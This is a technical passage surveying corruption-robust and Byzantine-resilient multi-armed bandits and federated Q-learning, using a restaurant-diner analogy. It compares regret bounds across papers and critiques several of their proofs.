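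If the diner knows C, he can add C/n to his margins. He then keeps the better restaurant, but he explores for longer even when nobody lies. To avoid this, *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* runs about log T copies of the elimination method in parallel. The learner uses the first copy most often and each later copy half as often as the one before. A copy that runs on one evening in 1,000 receives only about a thousandth of the corruption, so it drops arms slowly but reliably. When it drops an arm, all the faster copies drop it too. The learner doesn't need to know C, but the regret bound multiplies C by about K/Δ for each bad arm. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and C = 10, this term is 200, ignoring logarithms.

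### How early lies fade

BARBAR, the method in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduces the corruption term to KC, which is 20 in the same example. It never permanently drops an arm, and it discards old rewards.

1. The learner divides the run into epochs, each about four times as long as the last.
2. At the start of an epoch, it estimates every arm's gap from the rewards of the previous epoch alone.
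3. It plans about 1/gap² trials of each arm, up to a limit that grows with the epochs. An arm that looks 0.1 worse than the best gets about 100 trials, and one that looks 0.5 worse gets about four (both times a logarithmic factor).
4. In each round it picks an arm at random, in proportion to the planned trials.

The random choice protects arms that the learner rarely tries, because the adversary has to alter the rewards before it knows which arm the learner will pick. If an arm gets a tenth of the trials, the learner sees only about a tenth of the altered rewards for that arm. In an epoch of N rounds, C units of corruption therefore shift any arm's average by at most about 2C/N, apart from noise.

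This error affects later epochs only by changing how many trials each arm gets in the next epoch, and so how accurately the learner measures it then. In the proof, an old error's influence shrinks by a factor of eight per epoch. Since epochs grow by a factor of four, the regret the error can cause halves with each epoch.

Suppose the adversary spends 10 units in an epoch of 100 evenings and nothing afterwards. Without the proof's constant factors, the extra regret from one bad restaurant is at most:

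| Epoch after the lies | Length | Remaining influence | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Second | 1,600 | 0.025 | 40 |
| Third | 6,400 | 0.003 | 20 |

The sum stays below 160 however long the run lasts. The adversary also gains nothing by waiting, because if it spends the same 10 units in an epoch of 1,600 evenings, the error is only 0.0125 and the extra regret in the following epoch of 6,400 evenings is again 80. The total damage therefore depends on C but not on T.

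The factor of K comes from the length of each epoch, which is the total number of trials planned for all the arms. If the adversary hides the best arm for a whole epoch, all K arms look equally good. The learner then plans many trials of every arm, and the next epoch becomes up to K times as long. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* describes a case where the learner loses about (K − 1)C this way. With 100 restaurants and C = 50, that is about 5,000.

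*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removes the factor by fixing the length of every epoch in advance. Its method, BARBAT, plans the trials of most arms as before and gives all the remaining rounds to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. Corruption can still change which arm looks best, but it can't lengthen the epoch. The corruption term falls to order C, which matches the lower bound.

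No method can achieve this against an adversary who sees the learner's choice before acting. Such an adversary uses none of its budget while a diner is at a bad restaurant and one unit whenever he visits the good one. A diner who doesn't know which of K restaurants is good would have to visit each about C times, for a total regret of about KC. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) cites a lower bound of this order, which is dC for linear bandits, and matches it up to logarithmic factors when the learner knows C, even if the true rewards also change from round to round. The team methods described next all assume the weaker adversary, who acts before seeing the choice.

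### Whose regret the team bounds measure

Liu, Li and Li (2021), in *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, were the first to study the budget model for teams. They define both the corruption budget C and the regret as totals over all learners. They prove that, for methods that do well without corruption, the group's expected regret must include a term of order C. Each of the M learners therefore loses at least about C/M on average because of corruption.

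Their own method has a group regret of about MC + K/Δ, ignoring logarithms, or an average of C + K/(MΔ) per learner. Sharing thus divides the ordinary part of the bound, K/Δ, by M, but leaves the corruption part as large as if one learner faced the whole budget alone.

This is probably because the method divides the arms among the learners. Each learner tests only about K/M of the arms, plus the one that currently looks best, so a single learner may supply nearly all the data on an arm. The adversary can hide the best restaurant from the whole team with one unit of corruption per evening if only one diner tests it, but needs 100 units per evening if all 100 diners do. Dividing the arms reduces communication, but it can also reduce the corruption needed for an attack by a factor of up to M.

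Later papers make the original bound look worse than it is. Hu and Chen list it as MC in the same table as their own C/M, and so do Hu and colleagues, whose table is labelled as individual regret. The entry is valid, since no member can lose more than the whole group, but it makes the improvement look like a factor of M², or 10,000 for a team of 100. If both bounds refer to the average learner, the improvement is from C to C/M, a factor of M, or 100 for the same team.

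Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, allow learners to have different sets of arms, as when diners live in different parts of town. Their group regret contains the term (M/M_min)·C, where M is the number of learners, M_min is the number who can try the least widely available arm, and C is the corruption budget. If everyone has the same arms, this term is C. If the least accessible restaurant is open to only ten of 100 diners, it is 10C. The average per learner is C/M_min, as if the whole budget were split among only those ten diners.

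The table converts the corruption terms to a common unit, with an example for M = 100 and C = 1,000.

| Method | Term in the paper | Whose regret | Average per learner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | MC | Group | C | 1,000 |
| Ghaffari and colleagues, same arms | C | Group | C/M | 10 |
| Ghaffari and colleagues, M_min = 10 | (M/M_min)·C | Group | C/M_min | 100 |
| Hu and Chen | C/M | Each learner | C/M | 10 |
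| Hu and colleagues, direct communication | C/M | Each learner | C/M | 10 |

The bounds in the last two rows are stronger than a group bound of C, because a group bound would allow one learner to bear most of the loss. In Hu and Chen's team method, all learners pick arms with the same probabilities. At the end of each epoch, they broadcast their total reward from each arm and compute the same estimates from these totals, so they all have the same expected regret. Hu and colleagues extend the bound to networks in which learners can reach only some of the others. They also add a filter that removes the C term when the attack reaches few enough learners.

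The constants in these methods are large, and they affect lone learners most. With two restaurants, BARBAT's settings give a lone diner a first epoch of about 5,600 evenings, in which he picks restaurants at random. In a team of 100, the first epoch takes about 90 evenings because everyone contributes data. The next three last about 390, 1,700 and 7,300, so each diner has to broadcast only four times in 10,000 evenings. A lone diner would hardly use this method for such a short run, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of sharing. Still, a team can use cautious settings that would be impractical for one learner.

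### When sharing dilutes an attack and when it spreads one

Suppose 100 diners choose between two restaurants with a gap of 0.1, and the adversary uses 1,000 units of corruption on the ratings that one diner sees. That is enough to hide the gap from him on all 10,000 evenings, so he could lose up to 1,000 by learning alone. The others would each lose about 10 alone, ignoring constants. If all 100 share data through a method with a corruption term of C/M, the bound on each diner's loss is about 0.1 + 10, or 10.1, which is far lower for the targeted diner and almost unchanged for the others.

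With a larger budget, the victims still gain but the others may not. If the adversary spends 5,000 units on five diners, the bound for each member rises to about 50. If the bound is accurate, the 95 who were not attacked would have done better alone. When the adversary attacks everyone equally, each learner faces C/M units of corruption with or without sharing. Pooling then adds no corruption and still reduces the exploration each learner has to do, so everyone gains.

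The bound is often too pessimistic for attacks on a few learners. If ratings run from 0 to 1, one diner's false ratings can shift an average over 100 diners by at most 0.01, so they can't hide a gap of 0.1, however long the attack lasts. This holds only if the site enforces the range and each diner supplies a similar share of the data on every restaurant.

*Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that, without such limits, an attacker can mislead a whole team by altering only the rewards that one learner observes. The team uses CO-UCB, a standard method in which learners share every reward immediately and play the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. The attacker can steer all the learners to the worst arm in all but about K log T rounds by keeping the pooled averages of the other arms low.

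The attack needs little corruption because the team rarely tries an arm once it looks bad, so the attacker rarely has to alter that arm's rewards again. With K arms and T rounds, the total alteration is of order K log T and doesn't grow with the size of the team. For 20 arms and 100,000 rounds, K log T is about 230. Misleading 100 separate learners would take roughly 100 times this amount, so sharing cuts the corruption needed per learner by a factor of about 100.

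This attacker is stronger than the one in the C/M bounds. It sees which arm the learner picked before acting, and the learner accepts rewards of any size, so one false reward can outweigh everyone else's honest data. The result doesn't contradict the bounds for robust teams, because those bounds don't cover this attacker.

Differences between learners can make the attack harder. Suppose one diner can visit restaurants A, B and C, but another can visit only A and B. The attacker wants the first diner to choose C, the worst of the three. The second diner has to keep visiting A or B, and his honest ratings keep correcting the first diner's estimates. Zuo and colleagues prove that the attacker must then use an amount of corruption proportional to T. The attacker may still be able to mislead other learners with little corruption, so Zuo and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a large group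 of learners who can all be misled this way.

An experiment tested this on 20 learners and 20 arms over 100,000 rounds, with five arms available to each learner. The attack caused the average regret per round to level off above zero, even though the attacker's average cost per round approached zero.

### Does sharing raw samples multiply the damage?

Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, argues that the damage depends on what learners send one another. The paper considers rewards with several components, such as speed and reliability, which a known formula combines into one score. Its adversary is the stronger kind, who sees each learner's choice before altering the reward. It gives these bounds for the group's regret, ignoring logarithms and the formula's sensitivity to errors:

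- √(KMT) + MC if learners share every individual reward;
- √(KMT) + C if they share only the total reward and number of trials for each arm.

Neither bound multiplies C by K, even against this stronger adversary, because the margins of error depend on how much corruption each arm received. Learners would not normally know this amount.

According to the paper, sharing raw rewards among 100 learners would make the corruption term 100 times as large. This is hard to reconcile with its assumption that every learner's messages reliably reach all the others after each round. Suppose 100 diners each rate a restaurant once, and the adversary changes one rating from 1 to 0. If the diners share all 100 ratings, each calculates an average that is 0.01 too low. They get the same average if they share totals and counts instead.

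The difference comes from how Shi counts averages. The paper defines effective corruption as each alteration multiplied by the number of averages that contain it. When learners share raw rewards, the paper counts one average per learner, so the effective corruption is MC. When they share totals, the paper counts the M identical averages as a single "synchronized" one, so the effective corruption is only C.

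The proof of the upper bound then uses effective corruption to limit the error in each learner's average. But each average contains an altered reward only once, so its error depends on C, not MC. If we use the actual corruption in the same proof, the bound for raw rewards also becomes √(KMT) + C.

Shi also offers a lower bound of order MC for raw rewards, which would make the difference real. In the proof, the adversary hides a gap of C/(8T) between two arms for the whole run. This uses C/(8T) of its budget, on average, each time a learner tries the better arm. The team makes MT choices, so if half of them go to the better arm, the adversary needs MC/16 in total. For 100 learners, that is about six times its budget of C. The argument therefore works only for very small teams, where M is just a constant factor, and doesn't establish a loss that grows with M.

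A simpler objection is that learners who receive raw rewards can add them up and use any method designed for totals. Sharing raw rewards therefore can't force a team to do worse than sharing totals.

In the paper's simulations, with 20 arms, 10,000 rounds and teams of five, ten and 20, regret did rise about M times as fast with C when learners shared raw rewards. The margins of error may explain this, because the method widens them in proportion to effective corruption. Learners who share raw rewards therefore allow for M times as much corruption as the others do, and they explore more even though their averages are no less accurate.

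Under other assumptions, corruption can actually be amplified. For example, if learners forward one another's messages, the same false rating could reach a learner by several routes. A learner who mistook the copies for separate ratings would give it too much weight. Forwarded totals could cause the same error, so each observation should be labeled with its source and round.

### How many verified observations restore learning

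If C is of order MT, the adversary can alter a fixed share of all the rewards, and no method can guarantee sublinear regret from those rewards alone. Shi therefore lets the team verify a limited number of observations, which the adversary can't alter. A learner must decide whether to verify an observation before it sees the reward. In the restaurant example, a trusted inspector might accompany some diners and record what they really thought of the meal.

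The team spreads the verified observations evenly over the arms and uses only these to compute an average and a margin of error for each arm. Once the lower end of one arm's interval is above the upper ends of all the others, everyone commits to that arm. The number of verified observations needed is of order

K·log(KMT)/Δ²

for a single reward per trial, where Δ is the smallest gap. It doesn't depend on C. With several reward components, the requirement also grows with the square of the formula's sensitivity to errors and the logarithm of the number of components.

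For two restaurants with a gap of 0.1 between them, 100 diners and 10,000 evenings, the constants in the proof give a requirement of about 29,000 verified ratings for 95% confidence, or about 3% of the million ratings the team produces. With a gap of 0.01, the requirement rises to 2.9 million, more than the team produces. Verification is therefore practical when one arm is clearly better. It may be impossible when the arms are nearly equal, though a wrong choice then loses less reward per round.

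If all 100 diners verify every meal from the first evening, they finish in about 290 evenings. They spend half of those evenings at the worse restaurant, so each diner loses about 15. The paper's general bound also covers teams that spread their verifications out over time. But its proof assumes that diners lose no more on their unverified choices in the meantime than they would without corruption. An adversary with a large budget could make them lose much more, unless the team verifies first.

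Sharing helps here even when almost all other data are false. By the same calculation, a diner alone would need about 22,000 verified meals, more than twice as many as he eats in the whole run. In simulations with 20 arms and corruption on the order of MT, Shi found that the team's regret dropped sharply once the number of verified observations passed the predicted threshold. Learners who shared only recommendations, without the verified evidence behind them, still had high regret.

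## Teams without a central server

RCLB needs an honest server to collect every report and decide which arms the team drops. Without one, each learner has to work out for itself whom to trust. It can accept only recommendations and test them against its own rewards before relying on them, or it can filter its neighbours' reports itself, as the server would.

### Tips that each learner tests

Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a team of n honest and m corrupted learners, so that M = n + m. Their method suits a town with so many restaurants that no diner can try them all. Each honest learner works with a short list of arms:

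1. It starts with about K/n arms that it keeps for the whole run, plus two places for arms that can change.
2. The run consists of phases that grow longer. During a phase, the learner plays only the arms on its list, always choosing the one with the highest optimistic estimate.
3. At the end of the phase, it asks another learner, chosen at random, for a tip. An honest learner names the arm it played most in that phase. A corrupted one may name any arm.
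4. If the tip is not yet on the list, it replaces whichever of the two changeable arms the learner played less.
5. If the recommended arm does not become the learner's most played arm in the next phase, the learner blocks the adviser, which means that it stops asking for that adviser's tips for a while.

In the simulations, the phases end on square-numbered evenings (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), so a diner asks for 100 tips in 10,000 evenings. Each tip is only the name of a restaurant.

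The later a bad tip comes, the longer the block. A block for a bad tip on evening t lasts until about evening t², which is evening 100 for a tip on evening 10 and evening 1,000,000 for a tip on evening 1,000. Early blocks are short because honest diners also give bad tips when they have eaten few meals, and long blocks then would stop good tips from spreading. Later, a bad tip is much stronger evidence of dishonesty. Vial and colleagues compare the rule to Stack Exchange's suspensions of 7, 30 and 365 days for successive violations, although their blocks grow with time rather than with the number of offences.

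### Where m + K/n comes from

When all bad arms have the same gap Δ, each honest learner's regret is of order (m + K/n)(log T)/Δ in the long run. The main steps of the argument are as follows.

1. As for a lone learner, each bad arm on the list costs about (log T)/Δ.
2. Some honest learner has the best arm on its permanent list. Once it has recognised that arm, it recommends it to everyone who asks. After a time that does not depend on T, all honest learners play the best arm most and recommend nothing else.
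3. From then on, the permanent arms cost each learner about (K/n)(log T)/Δ.
4. Only corrupted learners can still put new bad arms on the list. Because each block lasts until the square of its starting time, a liar's last few bad tips come at about T^(1/8), T^(1/4) and √T. If each bad arm stays on the list until the next bad tip replaces it, the last one costs up to (log T)/Δ, the one before it half as much, and the one before that a quarter.
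5. These costs add up to about 2(log T)/Δ per liar, however many arms it recommends. (The constant in the paper is 3.) The m liars therefore add a term of order m(log T)/Δ.

The number m + K/n works like the number of arms that the learner has to explore. Suppose that the town has 1,000 restaurants.

| Honest learners n | Corrupted learners m | m + K/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |
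| 90 | 10 | 21 |
| 900 | 100 | 101 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 |

With 90 honest diners and ten liars, each honest diner has about as much to explore as a lone diner in a town with 21 restaurants. His regret is about 1/47 of what it would be alone, or about 1/20 with the constants in the theorem.

This bound is worse for a team ten times as large with the same share of liars, because it depends on the number of liars, m, not their share. Each liar can make every honest diner test a few bad restaurants. If a tenth of the members are liars, the best team size for this town is about 105. RCLB's bound, by contrast, always falls as the team grows at a fixed α. Vial and colleagues suspect that the dependence on m is unavoidable when learners exchange only tips, since a liar can behave honestly until late in the run.

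In the last row of the table, ten of the eleven team members are liars. A median would be useless, but honest diners still have to explore only a fifth as much as they would alone. They can tolerate a lying majority because they never take a vote. Each diner uses tips only to choose what to try, then decides from his own meals whether to keep going there.

The method has no advantage when there are only two restaurants. It reduces the number of restaurants each learner explores, but it doesn't average out the noise in anyone's ratings.

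It also works only if at least one honest learner has the best arm on its permanent list. If the team of 100 divided the restaurants among its members, there would be a 10% chance that the best one went to a liar, who could withhold it from the others. Random lists that overlap reduce this risk. With 90 honest diners, the risk falls to 5% if each list has about 34 restaurants instead of 11, but each diner then has about 44 restaurants to explore instead of 21.

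The theorem is informative only for extremely long runs. Its bound contains a term that grows with log T and another for the time the best arm takes to spread. With the simulation settings, the second term is of order (S/Δ²)⁸, where S is the number of permanent arms. For S = 12 and Δ = 0.1, that is about 4 × 10²⁴.

The simulations are better evidence of how the method performs in runs of ordinary length. With 100 arms, 25 honest learners and ten corrupted ones, blocking cut regret by more than half. Regret was then closer to that of a team that knew from the start which learners were corrupted than to that of learners working alone. It was similar whether the corrupted learners recommended random arms or the bad arms that each learner had tried least. The method also did well on arms based on real film ratings.

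### One liar is enough without blocking

The method without blocking comes from earlier work on honest teams, where its regret is of order (K/n)(log T)/Δ. Vial and colleagues prove that a single corrupted learner can cancel this gain simply by recommending arms at random. Because the honest learners never stop asking it for recommendations, every bad arm keeps returning to each honest learner's list, and each honest learner eventually has to test all the bad arms. The regret is then of order K(log T)/Δ, the same as for a learner working alone, no matter how many honest learners there are.

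The result concerns very long runs. With 100 honest diners, one liar and 1,000 restaurants, a diner asks the liar for a tip about once in 100 phases, and the liar names any given restaurant once in 1,000 tips. So about 100,000 phases pass before he names the same restaurant to that diner again, and phase 100,000 ends on evening ten billion. In a run of 10,000 evenings, a single random liar would hardly be noticeable. But in a simulation with ten liars among 35 learners, the team without blocking already lost most of its advantage over learning alone.

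### When learners can ask only their neighbours

The analysis of blocking assumes that every learner can ask every other learner, so each can hear about the best arm directly from one that has it on a permanent list. In most social networks, this information has to pass through several learners. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) shows that the blocking rule can then do great harm, because honest learners block one another.

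In their example, the honest learners are diners arranged in a line, and one liar is a neighbour of all of them. There is one excellent restaurant, several mediocre ones of almost equal quality, and many bad ones. The diners in the right half of the line know only bad restaurants at first. Suppose Bob, Carol and Dan sit next to one another in that half, so news of the excellent restaurant must reach Bob, then Carol, then Dan.

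1. In phase 256, the liar tells Carol about a mediocre restaurant, which is better than anything she knows.
2. Carol then asks Bob for a tip. He honestly names his favourite, which is bad.
3. Carol tries it, prefers the mediocre restaurant and blocks Bob until phase 66,564.
4. When that block ends, the liar tells Dan about a slightly better mediocre restaurant. Dan asks Carol, finds her honest tip worse and blocks her.

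At other times, the liar avoids being blocked himself by recommending restaurants that the diner is about to favour anyway, which he can predict because meals in this example have no random variation. Carol's block on Bob ends on about evening 4.4 billion, and Dan's block on Carol ends on about evening 2 × 10¹⁹. The whole chain of events is unlikely in a long line, but the delays are so long that they dominate the average. The last learner's expected regret grows almost in proportion to T until T is at least of order exp(exp(n/3)).

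Carol's mistake was to judge Bob just after changing her own mind. The repaired rule therefore blocks an adviser only if two conditions hold:

- the learner has played the recommended arm only a few times by the end of the phase;
- the learner's own favourite arm has stayed the same for a long time.

In one version covered by the theorem, a learner in phase 300 can block an adviser only if the learner's own favourite has not changed since phase 10. Carol's favourite has just changed, so she can't block Bob.

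Under this rule, honest neighbours eventually stop blocking each other. Suppose Carol has had the same favourite for a long time. Bob has almost certainly asked her for a tip by now and tested her favourite, so whatever he recommends must be about as good. When Carol tries his tip, it does well enough for her to play it often, so the first condition for blocking him is not met.

Once these mistaken blocks stop, news of the best arm spreads like a rumour. The long-run regret of learner i is of order

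(m_i + K/n)(log T)/Δ,

where m_i is the number of its neighbours who are corrupted. In the town with 1,000 restaurants, 90 honest diners and ten liars, a diner with one corrupted neighbour has about 12 restaurants to explore, compared with 21 if he could ask everyone. A diner with no corrupted neighbours is as well off in the long run as if there were no liars at all. Having few neighbours limits his exposure to bad tips, although good news takes longer to arrive.

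The theorem assumes that the honest learners form a connected network. If the only path between two groups of honest learners runs through an adversary, the adversary can withhold information about the best option from one group.

Vial and colleagues repeated the earlier simulations on random networks in which each possible link existed with a probability of 1, 1/2 or 1/4. As links became rarer, the original rule did worse than no blocking. Against liars who recommended the least-tried bad arms, it did worse than no communication. The repaired rule beat both no blocking and no communication at every density, although the original rule did slightly better than the repaired one when everyone could ask everyone. In these tests, the repaired rule used less cautious settings than the theorem's, which the researchers found too conservative in practice.

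### Averaging neighbours' reports

Tips reduce the number of arms a learner must explore, but only shared data can reduce the noise. In the filtering method of *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits*, described earlier, learners send their neighbours the average reward and number of trials for each arm in every round. Before trimming, each learner ignores neighbours that have much less data on an arm than it does.

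Many methods for honest networks have learners repeatedly average their neighbours' latest estimates, so that information travels across the network. A lie can then pass from one estimate to the next and never fade. In the paper's example, three honest learners and one liar study an arm with an average reward of 1/2, and the liar always reports 1/3. Even if everyone trims the extreme reports, the honest estimates stay too low by at least 1/24 on average, however much data the learners collect. Learners avoid this by sending only their own averages instead of combined estimates, because their own averages get closer to the truth as they collect more data.

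The resulting bound, as noted earlier, is never worse than UCB1's but less than four times better. If b of the neighbours' reports survive the filtering, the leading term of the UCB1 bound is multiplied by

κ/4 + κ/(4(b + 1)) + 1/(b + 1)²,

where κ is a setting between 1 and 2 that determines how much less data a neighbour may have. Suppose 100 learners can all communicate and each allows for ten liars. At most 79 reports survive, and for κ = 1 the factor is 0.253. If the learners knew that everyone was honest and trimmed nothing, it would still be 0.253.

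The limit of one quarter therefore comes from the proof, not from the liars. A false report that survives trimming falls between two honest reports that were trimmed, so the proof replaces it with a weighted average of those two. It then allows for one honest report having half the total weight. The variance of a weighted average depends on the squares of the weights, so a weight of one half contributes one quarter.

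The paper also gives a lower bound of order

(log T)/(N − 2f + 1),

where N is the number of a learner's neighbours and f the number who may be corrupted. If fewer than 2f neighbours exist, the denominator is 1. For N = 99 and f = 10, the denominator is 80, so this bound would allow a much larger gain than the factor of four in the upper bound.

But the lower bound does not apply to every possible method. Its proof multiplies the rate at which a lone learner gathers data by the number of reports left after the paper's own filter discards 2f of them, and a different filter might keep more. The proof also treats all the remaining reports as clean, so it leaves out any error that false reports cause by shifting the estimate.

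In a simulation with five learners, one of them corrupted, all four honest learners had lower regret than they would have had alone. However, the theorem doesn't show that a learner with 1,000 neighbours does much better than one with ten.

### Does trimming remove the liars' influence?

Hu and colleagues claim a much larger gain. According to their abstract, their method, DeMABAR, can "almost completely eliminate the influence" of attacks on a small number of learners, and it also withstands learners who may lie without limit. It works in epochs, like the methods for a corruption budget. At the end of each epoch, a learner receives its neighbours' results. For each arm, it discards the highest and lowest share α of the results and averages the rest. Learners do not pass on one another's results, since a liar could alter them. They send messages only once per epoch rather than every round.

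Theorem 2 of the paper gives the bound mentioned earlier. For two arms, when everyone can communicate directly, it is of order 1/((1 − 2α)MΔ), ignoring logarithms. This bound keeps falling as the team grows, which cannot be right for very large teams, because the α√T lower bound does not fall with M. Suppose each diner posts a thumbs up or a thumbs down, about half of the ratings are positive, α = 0.1 and T = 10,000. Such ratings have a spread of 0.5, which halves the figures in the earlier example. When the gap is about 0.0007, even a diner who also trusts his own record has a regret of at least about 3 in one of the two problems. The bound in Theorem 2, with its logarithms but without its constants, falls below 3 in a team of about 500,000. With the constants in the proof, it falls below 3 only in a team of billions, so the contradiction has no practical importance by itself, but it does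 show that the proof contains an error.

The error is in the lemma that limits how far the trimmed mean can be from the truth. Lemma 4 covers a limited number of corrupted learners under a budget, and Lemma 12 repeats the argument for unlimited liars. Like the proof for the UCB1-based method, the argument replaces each surviving false report with a weighted average of two honest ones. This correctly turns the trimmed mean into a weighted average of honest reports only. The argument then applies a standard inequality for sums of independent observations as if the weights were fixed in advance, but the weights depend on how the reports rank, so they are not independent of the noise.

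The earlier example, in which ten of 100 diners report enormous values, shows the difference. Trimming removes those ten reports and the ten lowest honest ones. The remaining 80 are all genuine and have equal weight. If the honest reports follow a bell curve, the average of those 80 is about 0.21 spreads above the truth.

As with the median, the shift is of order α/√s when each diner reports an average over s visits, and adding diners does not reduce it.

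### How large a team must be for the error to matter

DeMABAR has a generous safety margin, which hides the problem in smaller teams. The proof needs every estimate to be accurate to within one eighth of the gap that the learner estimated in the previous epoch. To achieve this, each learner makes about

λ/((1 − 2α)M·g²)

trials of an arm, where g is that estimated gap and λ = 512·log(2MT). As in RCLB, a larger team makes fewer trials per learner, so the liars can shift the trimmed mean further.

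The paper doesn't compare this shift with its margin, but we can use its constants to compare them in the earlier example of two nearly equal restaurants with thumbs-up ratings.

1. DeMABAR divides a diner's total reward by the planned number of visits, not the actual number, which varies by chance. This raises the spread per visit from 0.5 to about 0.61.
2. With α = 0.1, the liars can therefore shift the trimmed mean by about 0.21 × 0.61 = 0.13, divided by the square root of the number of visits per diner.
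3. For M = 100 and T = 10,000, λ is about 7,400, and each diner makes about 93/g² visits. The shift is about 0.014g, while the proof allows an error of 0.125g.
4. The number of visits falls as M grows, and the shift reaches 0.125g when M is about 11,000. By then, the random noise in the trimmed mean is only about a twentieth of the shift.

The lemma is therefore false for teams of more than about 11,000 learners when a tenth of them lie in this way (α = 0.1). The limit falls to about 2,000 for α = 0.3 and 1,500 for α = 0.4. In a team of 100 with α = 0.1, the allowed error is nine times the shift, so the theorem may well hold there, although its proof needs a separate term for the lies. A correct bound for teams of every size would need a term like the α²/Δ in RCLB's gap-dependent bound.

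The paper's experiments use a much smaller constant, λ = 5·log(4M²T). With that value, the same calculation gives a limit of only about 115 learners, but the proof does not cover this setting.

The proof in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* also treats its weights as fixed, but its margin of error is always at least half of UCB1's. On evening 10,000, with the same thumbs-up ratings and α = 0.1, the margin is about 20 times the shift, regardless of team size. The modest factor-of-four guarantee therefore allows for lies that the more ambitious bound does not.

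Hu and colleagues describe their regret as near-optimal and ask whether the remaining gap to the lower bound in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* can be closed. That lower bound leaves out the shift, so a method whose regret came close to the bound might not be close to the best possible regret in a large team with liars.

The simulation mentioned earlier, on a small network with two liars, does not settle how much sharing helps. Each honest learner has at most one liar as a neighbour. In one attack, the liars report roughly the opposite of the truth and exaggerate how much data they have. In the other, they add random errors to their reports. Under both attacks, IND-FTRL, which each learner runs alone, did about as well as DeMABAR.

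The simulated rewards have a spread of only 0.01, while the arms' averages range from 0.1 to 0.9. Trying two arms once each is usually enough to tell them apart, so a lone learner has little to gain from other learners' data. Neither attack is designed to exploit the shift that remains after trimming.

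## Reinforcement learning with corrupted participants

In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit problem, tonight's choice of restaurant can affect tomorrow's options. Suppose a diner is touring a region, and the restaurant he picks affects which town he reaches next, because one is beside the railway station and another is up a mountain road. The town is the state, the restaurant is the action, and the chances of reaching each possible next town are the transition probabilities. Corrupted learners can lie about where a choice leads as well as about how good the meal was, and a lie about one town can cause mistakes in another.

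### Why errors spread from state to state

A learner has to weigh tonight's reward against later ones, usually by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. (This γ is unrelated to the margin γ in RCLB.) With γ = 0.9, a reward ten evenings ahead counts for about a third as much as the same reward tonight, and a reward of 1 every evening is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10 in total.

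The action value Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted total for a learner who takes action a in state s and makes the best possible choices afterwards. If R(s, a) is the average immediate reward and s′ is the next state, then

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over the possible next states. A learner who knows Q* only has to pick the action with the highest value in each state.

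Suppose the mediocre restaurant by the station is worth 0.5 tonight but leads to a town where every meal is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, its action value is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. A better restaurant is worth 0.8 tonight but leads to a town where every meal is worth 0.6, so its action value is 0.8 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.2. If liars convince the team that meals in the second town are also worth 1, the team will estimate this value as 9.8 and choose the wrong restaurant, even though every report about the town they are in is true.

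Q-learning, a standard method for estimating Q*, keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair. After trying a pair, the learner moves that pair's entry towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward it saw and the maximum comes from its current table. An error in one entry therefore passes into the entries for earlier states, reduced by the factor γ. If corruption adds an error of up to b to every update, these errors can build up to b/(1 − γ), or 10b when γ = 0.9.

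### Averaging against a frozen table

Maity and Mitra limit this build-up in two papers from 2026, *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* and *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*. They study federated learning, in which learners keep their raw data and send only summaries to a server. All learners face the same problem.

In most federated Q-learning, each learner updates its own table many times between reports. Random differences in their data then make the honest tables drift apart, which makes false ones harder to spot. Maity and Mitra's method avoids this by dividing the run into epochs:

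1. The server sends its current table to every learner.
2. During the epoch, each honest learner collects data but leaves the table unchanged. For each state-action pair, it averages r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) over its n visits to that pair.
3. Each learner sends the server one average per pair.
4. For each pair, the server combines the reports by robust aggregation and moves its own entry towards the result.

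Because the table is frozen, all the honest averages for a state-action pair estimate the same number, and their spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations in each average. Suppose a single observation of r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) has a spread of 2, and ten of 100 learners are adversarial. If learners reported after every observation and the server took the median, the adversarial learners could shift each update by about 0.14 × 2 = 0.28. With γ = 0.9, the table could then be off by 2.8 however long the run lasted. If each learner averages 400 observations before reporting, the spread falls to 0.1, the shift to 0.014 and the possible error in the table to 0.14.

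The errors in the server's initial table shrink by a factor of roughly γ per epoch, so about log(MT)/(1 − γ) epochs are enough to get rid of them. For 100 learners, a million steps each and γ = 0.9, that is about 184 epochs of 5,400 steps. The number of messages therefore grows only logarithmically with the team size and the length of the run, and nearly all the extra data goes into longer epochs.

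### From √α to α

*Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* assumes that each learner can observe a random next state for every state-action pair in every round, as it could with a simulator. For rewards of size at most 1, the largest error in the final table is, with high probability, at most of order

(1/√(MT) + √α/√T) / (1 − γ)^(5/2),

ignoring logarithms. Both terms vanish as T grows, so the liars cause no permanent error.

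The power of 5/2 has three sources. Action values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so the noise in the reports can be too. Errors can build up over successive updates by another factor of 1/(1 − γ). Finally, the number of epochs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which shortens each epoch and adds a factor of 1/√(1 − γ). Multiplied together, these factors come to about 316 for γ = 0.9 and 100,000 for γ = 0.99.

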